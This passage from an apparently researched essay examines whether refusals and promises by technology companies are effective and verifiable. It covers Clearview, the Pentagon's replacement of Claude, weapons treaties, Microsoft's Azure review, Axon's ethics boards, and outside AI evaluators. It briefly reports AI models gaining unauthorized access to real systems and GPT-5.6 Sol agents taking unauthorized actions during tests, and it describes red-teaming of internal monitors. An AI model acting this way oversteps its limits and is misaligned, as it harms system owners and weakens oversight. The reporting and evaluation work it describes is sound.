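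American police could still buy the technology from Clearview AI, a New York company that had copied billions of photographs from websites and sold searches of them. Clearview already had police customers before June 2020, so the three companies' promises did not delay any department willing to use it. Federal agencies buy from it too. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview when it announced plans to buy six accounts, without inviting competitors, for missing-person investigations.

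Clearview also has a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates, according to *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026). Police may not need to buy face recognition from a company. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) describes a plan by the federal immigration agency to give its tool to thousands of police officers.

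Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned of something like this when he announced the company's promise, saying it would not serve the country if responsible companies were to "cede this market to those that are not prepared to make a stand". But the three companies probably couldn't have kept Clearview out by staying. Rekognition compares faces with a collection the customer supplies, whereas Clearview supplies the collection, so a detective with a photograph of a stranger would have wanted Clearview's product anyway.

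Smith wanted a law that would bind Clearview as well as Microsoft. By May 2021 Congress had not passed one, but several states and cities had banned or restricted police use of face recognition. The companies were not responsible for all of this, since San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, before they withdrew. But withdrawing gave them a commercial reason to support rules for everyone, because a company that has left a market loses nothing when legislators close that market to its rivals.

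Regulators can threaten Clearview in a way that Microsoft's refusal never did. The British data protection authority has fined the company for using people's photographs. Clearview is contesting the fine and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon had other replacements for Anthropic ready besides OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply its Grok model for classified work before the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed completely. Google followed in April, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had done the same by the start of May, according to *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026).

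Moving the work took longer than signing the contracts. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said he expected the last tenth or so of the classified work to move by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the work on Maven, the system Google's staff protested against in 2018, had moved "months ago".

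The whole change therefore took a little over half a year. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it switched, so Anthropic's refusal delayed its existing work very little, if at all. In the surveillance example, by contrast, a three-year delay accounted for most of the wrongful arrests that the refusal prevented.

The replacements came on looser terms. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters whenever the government asks. This resembles the case in which a rival's product does more harm than the original would have, but the actual harm depends on whether the Pentagon uses AI for the mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had ruled out. Outsiders may not find out, because the work is classified.

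The refusal may have affected the companies that stepped in. OpenAI's employees and customers could compare its deal with Anthropic's stand, and after they objected, OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance. Urwin reports that users left ChatGPT for Claude, which became the most popular free app in the App Store. A rival that takes over a refused contract can lose customers, and if it expects to lose enough, it may ask for stricter terms or turn the contract down.

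The next company to refuse the Pentagon, however, will probably be easier to replace than Anthropic was. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute, and that the priority was now "to get multiple models". This is also sensible purchasing, since any supplier can fall behind.

The hydrogen bomb was different because only two governments could have built one soon, and neither yet knew how. If York is right, the other side also learned what was possible from the first successful test. An AI company that declines to develop something nobody has built could likewise delay its rivals, provided it doesn't publish the method or announce that it works. It can achieve much less by declining to sell a kind of model that six competitors already offer.

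### "Better us than them"

Developers use the substitution objection to justify building as well as to dismiss refusals. If somebody is going to build the dangerous thing, they argue, it should be a democracy or a careful company. The Nobel laureate Harold Urey reluctantly supported the hydrogen bomb for this reason: "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Anthropic argues similarly that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

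The fact that someone else will build a dangerous technology justifies building it only if the rival's version would be more harmful and the careful developer would displace it or make it safer. A careful company might do this by winning customers who would otherwise have bought the worse product. If the rival sells just as much as before, the careful company has only added a second dangerous product.

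The developer may also be wrong about the rival. Bundy writes that President Roosevelt ordered the atomic bomb because of a "false fear" of what Hitler was trying to build. Or the developer's own work may push a hesitant rival to build the technology. Bethe warned in 1952 that if the United States publicly intensified its work on the hydrogen bomb, it would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon". The chance that a rival will build something therefore depends partly on what the developer does, and a developer who treats that chance as fixed will underestimate what a refusal could achieve.

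The reasoning also fails when everyone uses it. Suppose any one of ten companies could supply the whole market for a forbidden product. Each can truthfully say that its refusal alone would prevent nothing, even though all ten refusing would prevent all of the harm. A refusal is therefore worth more when it comes with an invitation to rivals to refuse too, as Fermi and Rabi proposed, or with support for a law that binds them.

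Some people would refuse even if they were sure it made no difference. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical weapons. George hates the work, but if he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take his place. Someone who counts only the harm would tell him to accept. Williams thought this ignored George's reasons for not wanting to do such work himself. Norbert Wiener acted on similar reasons when he withheld his paper from a missile engineer who could have found it elsewhere. A company may also refuse for such reasons, but if it tells the public that its refusal keeps them safer, it also needs to show that its rivals won't build the technology instead.

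## Can outsiders tell whether a promise is being kept?

A company that says its refusal protects the public also has to convince people that it isn't doing the work in secret. Governments have had the same problem with weapons treaties. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons set up no way to check compliance, while the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons had its own inspectors. Some governments cheated on each treaty, and in both cases much of the best evidence came from people who were not inspectors.

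### Biological weapons, on trust

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. His officials saw little military use for biological weapons when the country already had nuclear ones, and worried that such cheap weapons would mostly help poorer enemies.

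The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but it did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Kremlin papers to describe Biopreparat, a huge research organization that the government set up in the mid-1970s and passed off as civilian. Its work included developing genetically engineered pathogens.

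Outsiders got their first strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. *Deadly anthrax poison released from Soviet bio-weapons plant* (2009) puts the official death toll at 66 and attributes the leak to workers who failed to replace a filter. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. When the Carter administration publicly suggested a leak in 1980, some American allies and independent experts said its evidence was weak. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) explains that the meat story was believable because anthrax lived in the local soil and contaminated feed had caused small outbreaks among American livestock too. The argument lasted 13 years, and PBS reports that the weapons programme continued throughout.

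The secret began to come out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain and described the whole system. Hoffman's documents record how Soviet officials reacted. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the government had said, and the foreign ministry backed down. That summer the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet his American counterpart with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons."

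British and American experts finally visited some of the sites in January 1991. What they saw made them more suspicious, but the Soviet government kept denying everything. Hoffman also concludes that Soviet officials had misled President Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme. A leader may therefore sincerely say that a promise is being kept when subordinates have hidden the breach.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in May 1992 that military research had caused the epidemic. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and explained the long silence by saying that "nobody has asked me about it". By his account, the KGB had privately acknowledged the cause at the time, and its head had told the defence minister to shut the laboratories. The military moved them to another region instead.

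Western scientists could then investigate in the city itself. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* describes how, in 1992 and 1993, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson traced the outbreak to an aerosol from the military site. Local pathologists, who had saved samples from the autopsies, helped the team, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Ken Alibek, a former deputy chief of the Soviet programme who had moved to the United States, published an insider's account in 1999.

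Alibek also wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They assumed that the Americans had hidden their own programme better. The United States had in fact given up its biological weapons, but without inspections it couldn't prove this to the Soviets, whose disbelief gave them a reason to continue their own programme.

### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their weapons, the factories that made them and much of their ordinary chemical industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites, check them against the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed.

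Inspection has worked well for declared chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. OPCW (2023) reports that its inspectors had by then verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that member governments had declared. Four countries had still not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspectors who only visit declared sites will miss whatever a government leaves off the list. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets a government with doubts about another member ask for an explanation or request a *challenge inspection*, which can cover undeclared sites. No government had ever requested a challenge inspection when RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, explained the procedure during a dispute with Russia in 2021. The United States had accused Iran of cheating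 for years without requesting one. Governments may fear that a suspect would move its weapons before inspectors arrived and then cite the clean report as evidence that it had complied.

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). From 2014 the OPCW repeatedly said that it couldn't confirm the declaration was "accurate and complete". It kept asking questions, and Syria once refused a visa to one of its inspectors. Assad's forces used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018.

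After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government gave the OPCW more than 60,000 pages of documents and arranged 32 visits to suspected sites (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In May 2026 inspectors found a large hidden store of more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing it (Abdulghany, *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*). Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs by September (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW still doubts that anyone will ever produce a completely accurate list (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

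The inspectors did much better in Syria than anyone had done with Biopreparat. They noticed early that the numbers in Assad's declaration didn't add up, and said so in public for a decade. But they couldn't search the country without its government's help, so they couldn't show where the missing weapons were.

Russia is a harder case because the quantities are so small. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Three years later someone poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Russia asked the OPCW to send inspectors, but the organization's head said the visit did not happen because of conditions the Russian authorities set (Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*).

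Navalny survived the first poisoning, returned to Russia and died in prison in February 2024, of natural causes according to the Russian government. Two years later, the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that laboratories in their countries had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). Someone had reportedly smuggled the samples abroad (Meduza, *Russia killed opposition leader Alexey Navalny using a rare dart frog toxin*, 2026). Speaking for Germany, Korczynski told the OPCW that Russia had poisoned Navalny "not once, but twice with chemical weapons" (*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026). Russia's representative argued that toxins fall only under the biological convention (Meduza, *Europe says it has proof Russia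 fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*), which has no inspectors.

### Why a laboratory is harder to inspect than a bunker

An army that plans to use gas on a battlefield needs many tonnes of it, along with shells, filling machinery and guarded storage. Inspectors can count the shells and weigh the chemicals. But enough poison to kill one man fits in a small bottle, and inspectors could not hope to find every such bottle in Russia.

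A promise not to make biological weapons is hard to check on any scale, because germs reproduce. Bacteria that double every hour would, with enough food and large enough tanks, grow from one gram to more than a tonne in 20 hours. Real production is slower, but a government can still keep the option of germ warfare without a stockpile if it has a freezer of samples, some trained staff and a factory that makes something else in the meantime.

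Inspectors who did get into the factory might find nothing suspicious. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb, and a laboratory that develops treatments for plague has to keep plague. The 1972 convention allows all of this for peaceful purposes, so an inspector has to judge what the staff intend. Far more capacity than the vaccine requires, or soldiers guarding a supposedly civilian institute, may hint at a weapons programme. Pasechnik knew what the programme was for because he had worked on it.

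Intentions can be hard to judge even in an open society. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The government said both projects were defensive, meant to find out what an enemy could do. That was probably true, but American officials would have been very unlikely to accept the same explanation from Iran.

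Governments tried and failed to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Diplomats began negotiating a protocol in 1995 that would have made governments declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators said the visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat but would put American drug companies' trade secrets and details of American biodefence at risk. Other governments also had doubts, but the talks could not continue without the United States.

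Both American objections arise because harmless and harmful laboratories are similar. An inspector has to look at a lot of confidential work to learn whether any of it is sinister, and may still not find out. But visits don't have to catch a determined cheat to be useful. The visitors of January 1991 didn't prove anything, yet they gave their governments better grounds for pressing the Soviet Union. A government that is cheating and expects visitors also has to train its staff to repeat a cover story, and each extra person who knows the story is false might defect, as Pasechnik did.

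### What Microsoft could not see

A company that restricts how customers use its technology has to judge their purposes, as an arms inspector does, but usually with less access. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In early 2025 the company faced press reports and employee complaints about the Israeli military's use of its cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. It interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and hired an outside firm to help.

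In May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people or had broken the company's terms. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported that the company had also acknowledged selling the military advanced AI and cloud services during the war. Microsoft said its review was limited because it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli military did on clouds run by other companies.

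The surveillance that came to light that summer was on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, and not in either of those places. On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, *Palestine*, 2025). *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes a system that let intelligence officers play back and analyse the contents of millions of calls a day.

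Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, and on 25 September it cut off some of its services to the Israeli defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the investigators had never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They learned from Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents, emails and messages how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and that it was using AI services. Smith wrote that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, and that the newspaper's outside sources had information Microsoft "could not access".

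Microsoft had therefore made two promises that were hard to keep at the same time. It told the public that its technology wouldn't support mass surveillance, and told customers that it wouldn't look at their data. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want the privacy promise, and few people would want a cloud company to read everything it stores to check for misuse. But a company that doesn't look at its customers' data will often have to learn about their misconduct from somebody else.

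The Guardian's sources also told Microsoft where to look. The company presumably had records of the ministry's storage in May, but many customers store a lot of data, and this becomes suspicious only once somebody says what the data is. Microsoft said in its August announcement that it was acting on "additional and precise allegations".

The first review should not have reassured anyone very much. If 20 of 100 customers were breaking the rules, and reviewers caught only 30% of them because they couldn't open files, they would catch 6 and clear the other 14 along with the 80 honest customers. About 15% of the 94 cleared customers would still be breaking the rules, compared with 20% before the review. If reviewers caught 90% of offenders, they would clear only two of them, and the share would fall to about 2%.

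Some of the information may have been missing because employees didn't pass it on. Davies and Abraham report that senior people at Microsoft worried that some staff at its Israeli subsidiary had not told headquarters everything they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Microsoft has said that its top executives, including chief executive Satya Nadella, did not know that the unit was storing the calls on Azure. If so, they were in much the same position as Gorbachev, answering for a promise that people below them might have known was false.

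Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust as well. In May 2026, civil-liberties groups including EFF wrote to Microsoft asking it to publish the investigation's findings. The following month Microsoft released its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, a five-page document written by the company rather than its lawyers. According to the summary, Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft also promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' security clearances in some foreign countries, and a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. The channel may prove the most useful of these, since Microsoft first learned of the problem because people had talked to journalists.

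It is unclear whether the surveillance stopped. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions about this.

### Looking at an AI company from outside

Outsiders can most easily check what an AI company publishes. Anyone can compare today's policy with an archived copy, which is how the public learned that Google had dropped its line about weapons. The comparison shows whether the promise has changed, but not whether the company was keeping it.

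Outsiders can test released models themselves. They can ask a public chatbot for help with a forbidden task in thousands of ways, and they can download an open model and try retraining it. If the model helps, they have evidence that anyone else can reproduce. Repeated refusals are some evidence that the promise is being kept, but a cleverer question might still have worked.

Companies test models and use them internally before release, sometimes for months, and they never release some of them. The Seoul promise not to "develop" a model whose risks a company can't control applies to this stage, when hardly anyone outside the company can see the model. Even Moonshot's unusually open account of how it reduced its model's hacking skills relies on a comparison with a version that nobody outside the company has tested.

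Outsiders rely heavily on what companies disclose. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, and said it planned to have the evaluator METR conduct an independent review. A break-in leaves traces on someone else's computers, but if a model crosses a danger threshold during a test and never leaves the company's servers, only the staff who ran the test may know.

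AI companies, like biological laboratories, are harder to inspect than chemical weapons bunkers. The same chips and engineers can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, and a finished model is a set of files that someone can copy on to a few disks. But the largest training runs are easier to detect, because they need enormous numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed enforcing limits on training by monitoring these chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots matched the training that the developer had declared. Inspectors could discover an undeclared training run this way if they knew where the chips were, but they would learn much less about what a company did with a model afterwards.

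Promises are harder still to check on classified military networks, because even the company that made the model may be unable to see what happens there. Anthropic, for example, has no access to Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business, testified that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" (*Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war*, 2026), and the company told the appeals court the same thing in April (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

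The testimony helped Anthropic answer the charge of sabotage, but it also means the company could not have found out whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two bans in its terms. Microsoft could at least look up how much storage its customer was using. Google's employees raised the same problem when they asked the company to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)).

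Some people can see into those networks, including military lawyers, inspectors general and members of the congressional intelligence committees, but the law generally forbids them to tell the public what they find. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents revealing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and he fled the country. Anyone who noticed that the military was using an AI model for mass surveillance might also have to choose between staying silent and breaking the law.

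### The arithmetic of a small chance

Secrecy weakens a promise by shrinking the expected loss from a breach, even if the company would suffer badly once people found out. For a company that would lose $500 million if exposed, the middle column of the table gives the largest gain from a breach that would still leave it better off keeping its word. The last column gives the loss from exposure needed to deter a breach worth $100 million.

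| Chance of exposure | Largest gain the promise withstands | Loss needed to deter a $100 million breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $1 billion |
| 2% | $10 million | $5 billion |

A promise about a public product might belong near the top of the table, and one about a classified network near the bottom. At a 2% chance of exposure, cheating pays once a contract is worth a little over $10 million. A larger penalty could make up for the low chance of exposure in theory, but a $5 billion penalty would bankrupt many companies, which can't lose more than they have.

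Exposure is also less likely than it first appears, because several things have to go right. Suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody willing to talk notices the breach, a 50% chance that this person can produce convincing evidence, and a 50% chance that the company then fails to explain it away. The chance of exposure is then only 10%. In 2014 the OPCW noticed that Syria's declaration was wrong, but it didn't find the weapons until 2026. At Sverdlovsk, everyone could see that people had died of anthrax, but the Soviet government falsely blamed contaminated meat.

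Improving any one of these steps helps. If better protection for whistleblowers raised the first figure from 40% to 80%, the overall chance would double to 20%, and the promise would hold against a gain of up to $100 million instead of $50 million.

A broken promise is also more likely to be exposed as time passes, though this may not be enough to deter the people who would break it. A secret with a 5% chance of coming out each year has a 40% chance of coming out within ten years. A company that expects to be around for decades therefore has reason to worry, but a manager who plans to leave in two years faces a risk of just under 10%.

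## Do review boards and outside evaluators change what gets built?

A company that wants people to believe its promises can let outsiders in to look, so that nobody has to wait years for a leak. *External review* means that people whom the company doesn't employ or command examine its decisions or products. The term covers a panel of professors and former police officials that meets twice a year, and also a specialist who spends three weeks trying to defeat a company's monitoring systems. Five properties decide how tightly a review binds the company:

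- Who appoints the reviewers. A company that picks its own critics can pick mild ones.
- What they may see. Reviewers who see only finished products can't object while a product is still cheap to change.
- Whether they may publish. A warning that stays inside the company brings no pressure from customers, staff or legislators.
- Whether they can block a product or only advise against it.
- What happens when the company ignores them. If nothing happens, the company can take the advice it likes and leave the rest.

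A weakness in one property can undermine another. Suppose a company can hire any of three evaluators, each with a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake. If the company hires one and has to publish the result, an unsafe model has a 20% chance of getting a published pass. If it can hire all three and publish only the result it likes best, that chance rises to 49%, even though each evaluator is as careful as before. This assumes their mistakes are independent.

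### Axon and face recognition

Axon, which makes the Taser and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise on AI products for the police. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others, and offered each member up to $15,000 a year. Most of the civil-rights advocates Axon invited declined, and some objected to the non-disclosure agreements that members had to sign.

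Under those agreements, members could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public. They had to keep quiet about products still in development and any that Axon abandoned, so outsiders can't tell how many products the board talked the company out of. In return, Axon's engineers gave detailed answers to the members' detailed questions. Axon also promised to consult them at the earliest stages of new products. But their role was "not to formally approve particular products", so they could not block one.

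In June 2019 Axon's AI ethics board concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras. It wanted far greater accuracy and equal performance across races and other groups before it would reconsider. It also thought no city should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products at all, and the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* records that Axon agreed.

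Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, made a narrower promise in public. In the statement quoted by Complex, he said Axon would not be "commercializing" such products on its body cameras "at this time". That left the company free to continue its research. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) writes that "we never stopped working" and describes years of laboratory tests.

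Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for about six and a half years, until December 2025. The board probably wasn't the only reason. A year after its report, much larger companies also pulled back from police face recognition. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado that it had also "intentionally abstained" from using the technology on body cameras to proactively identify people. Axon might have waited without any advice. But it decided in 2019, when police agencies were asking for the product and the large companies had not yet withdrawn, which suggests that the board did influence the timing.

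The board had smaller successes too. Its members credit it with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to support legislation on licence plate readers.

### The Taser drone

Axon also asked the board about a drone that could fire a Taser. The board spent more than a year considering a limited trial in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In the spring of 2022 it voted eight to four against the trial. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

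On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, where surveillance cameras and AI would help activate them. The board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings. Axon gave it two days' notice of the announcement, according to a report by the news site Protocol quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith not to go public without the consultation that the board's operating principles required.

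Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role as "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but had now "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Axon paused the Taser drone project. Smith said the announcement had been meant to "initiate a conversation", as quoted in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

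Axon announced the drones despite an eight-to-four board vote against them, but a public resignation by board members stopped the project within days. The members' ability to embarrass the company gave them more power than their formal role did. However, they could resign only once, and afterward they could no longer see what Axon was planning. In January 2023 the former members published their report on the drones, with recommendations that included accuracy thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any use of force.

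### Axon tries both ideas again

In September 2022 Axon set up a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice-president leads it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. An investor, the Jubitz Family Foundation, complained that Smith still hadn't committed to following the new council's advice.

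By April 2023, ten months after the pause, Axon was again describing "less-lethal robotic payloads" as an early-stage opportunity. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones, some of which could carry a device as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. Axon told shareholders that police could have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings it had studied, but it didn't share the analysis with The Markup. It also pledged never to build "lethal" drones, which still allows the Taser drone.

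Axon had not shipped a Taser drone to any customer by then. By April 2025 it was offering Sky-Hero's machines to American tactical police, with optional strobe lights for "visual disruption", according to DroneLife (2025). It may still want the law to allow more. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which a lobbyist filed from the address of Axon's headquarters, lists work on the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025*, a bill for a federal trial of small nonlethal police drones. The lobbying shows that Axon is interested in this market, but it doesn't show that the company has decided to sell an armed drone.

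Axon returned to face recognition more openly. In December 2025 about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began wearing Axon cameras that could compare faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people. Trained staff reviewed the matches later, so officers did not learn of them on the street. The trial was to run for a month, in daylight only. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes it as a test of whether the technology works at all. Smith wrote that accuracy had improved greatly since 2019 and that Axon was acting on insights from its new council.

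Friedman replied that a trial was a good idea but this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish the tests behind its claim of better accuracy. Axon admitted that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so it isn't clear that the technology met the old board's standard of equal performance. The approval process also looked hurried. Edmonton's police sent their privacy assessment to Alberta's regulator on the day they announced the trial, and Biometric Update reports that the regulator warned them they did not yet have approval.

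The old board delayed face recognition by six years and the armed drone's development by perhaps ten months, although Axon had still not brought the drone to market more than a year after the resignations. The face recognition delay had some value for people whom an inaccurate camera would have misidentified. But the conditions in the board's advice lasted only as long as Axon chose to apply them.

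### Google's two boards

Google's boards achieved less. When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014, the press reported that an ethics board was a condition of the sale. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis later said that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google never named the board's members or published any findings, and later accounts describe a single meeting, at SpaceX in 2015.

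A condition of sale ought to be stronger than a promise in a blog post, because the buyer agrees to it in exchange for the company. But Google kept the terms private, so outsiders couldn't tell what it had agreed to or for how long. After the sale, the founders who had negotiated the condition worked for Google. Google's classified deal with the Pentagon in April 2026 covered Gemini, which Google DeepMind develops.

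In March 2019, Google publicly named eight outsiders to a council to advise it on applying its AI principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and the members never met to review anything. Choosing every member itself saved Google time, but meant that nobody else shared the blame when its staff rejected the choice.

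### What AI evaluators see, and when

The best-known outside groups that test AI models directly are METR, an American non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to catch misbehaving AI agents inside the company. METR later did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which is useful to a company whether or not it has promised anything.

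METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. METR (2025) reports that Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a pilot in 2025. To review a report dated February 2026, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each conclusion that rests on evidence the public can't see.

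This is far more than an outsider could learn from a press release, but Anthropic decides what to show. METR has no right to search, unlike weapons inspectors working under a treaty. After the 2025 pilot, METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

The reviews change what Anthropic writes. METR (2026) expected the company to revise its February report, and had already updated its review to account for the expected changes. But METR published its original review in May, and its reviews of Anthropic's August report in October and November. A review published two or three months after a report can improve the next report, but is too late for most decisions about the models the first one covers.

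Even a test before release may come too late, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. METR had argued in January 2025 that outsiders need to examine a model earlier, while the developer is still using it privately.

The UK AI Security Institute found a related problem when agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol twice took unauthorized actions during its tests. The actions involved real accounts and services outside the test, and the task required neither of them. The institute published the finding on 4 August, and members of Congress cited it in an oversight letter to OpenAI that Rep. Casar's office published. The institute is not a regulator and can't stop a release, but publishing the finding at least gave people with more power evidence to act on.

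The table applies the five properties to each group of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Who chose them | What they saw | What they could publish | Power to block | When the company went its own way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's first board | Axon, then Axon and the board | Products in development | Views on products already public | None | Nine resigned and Axon paused the drone |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Not public | Not public | Published nothing | Not public | Not public |
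| Google's 2019 council | Google | Nothing | Dissolved before publishing | None | Gave no advice to ignore |
| METR | Companies invite it | Models, private documents, answers from staff | Reviews, without confidential details | None | Can publish its disagreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Models that companies provide | Findings, including unwanted behaviour | None | Can publish its findings |

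METR and the institute have more technical skill than Axon's board had, and they can examine the product themselves. But they depend even more on the company's invitation. Axon's board could resign in protest and make headlines, whereas an evaluator that quits loses access to the models, and the company can look for a replacement. This gives METR a reason to be tactful, though it has kept publishing the vulnerabilities it finds.

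### Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators

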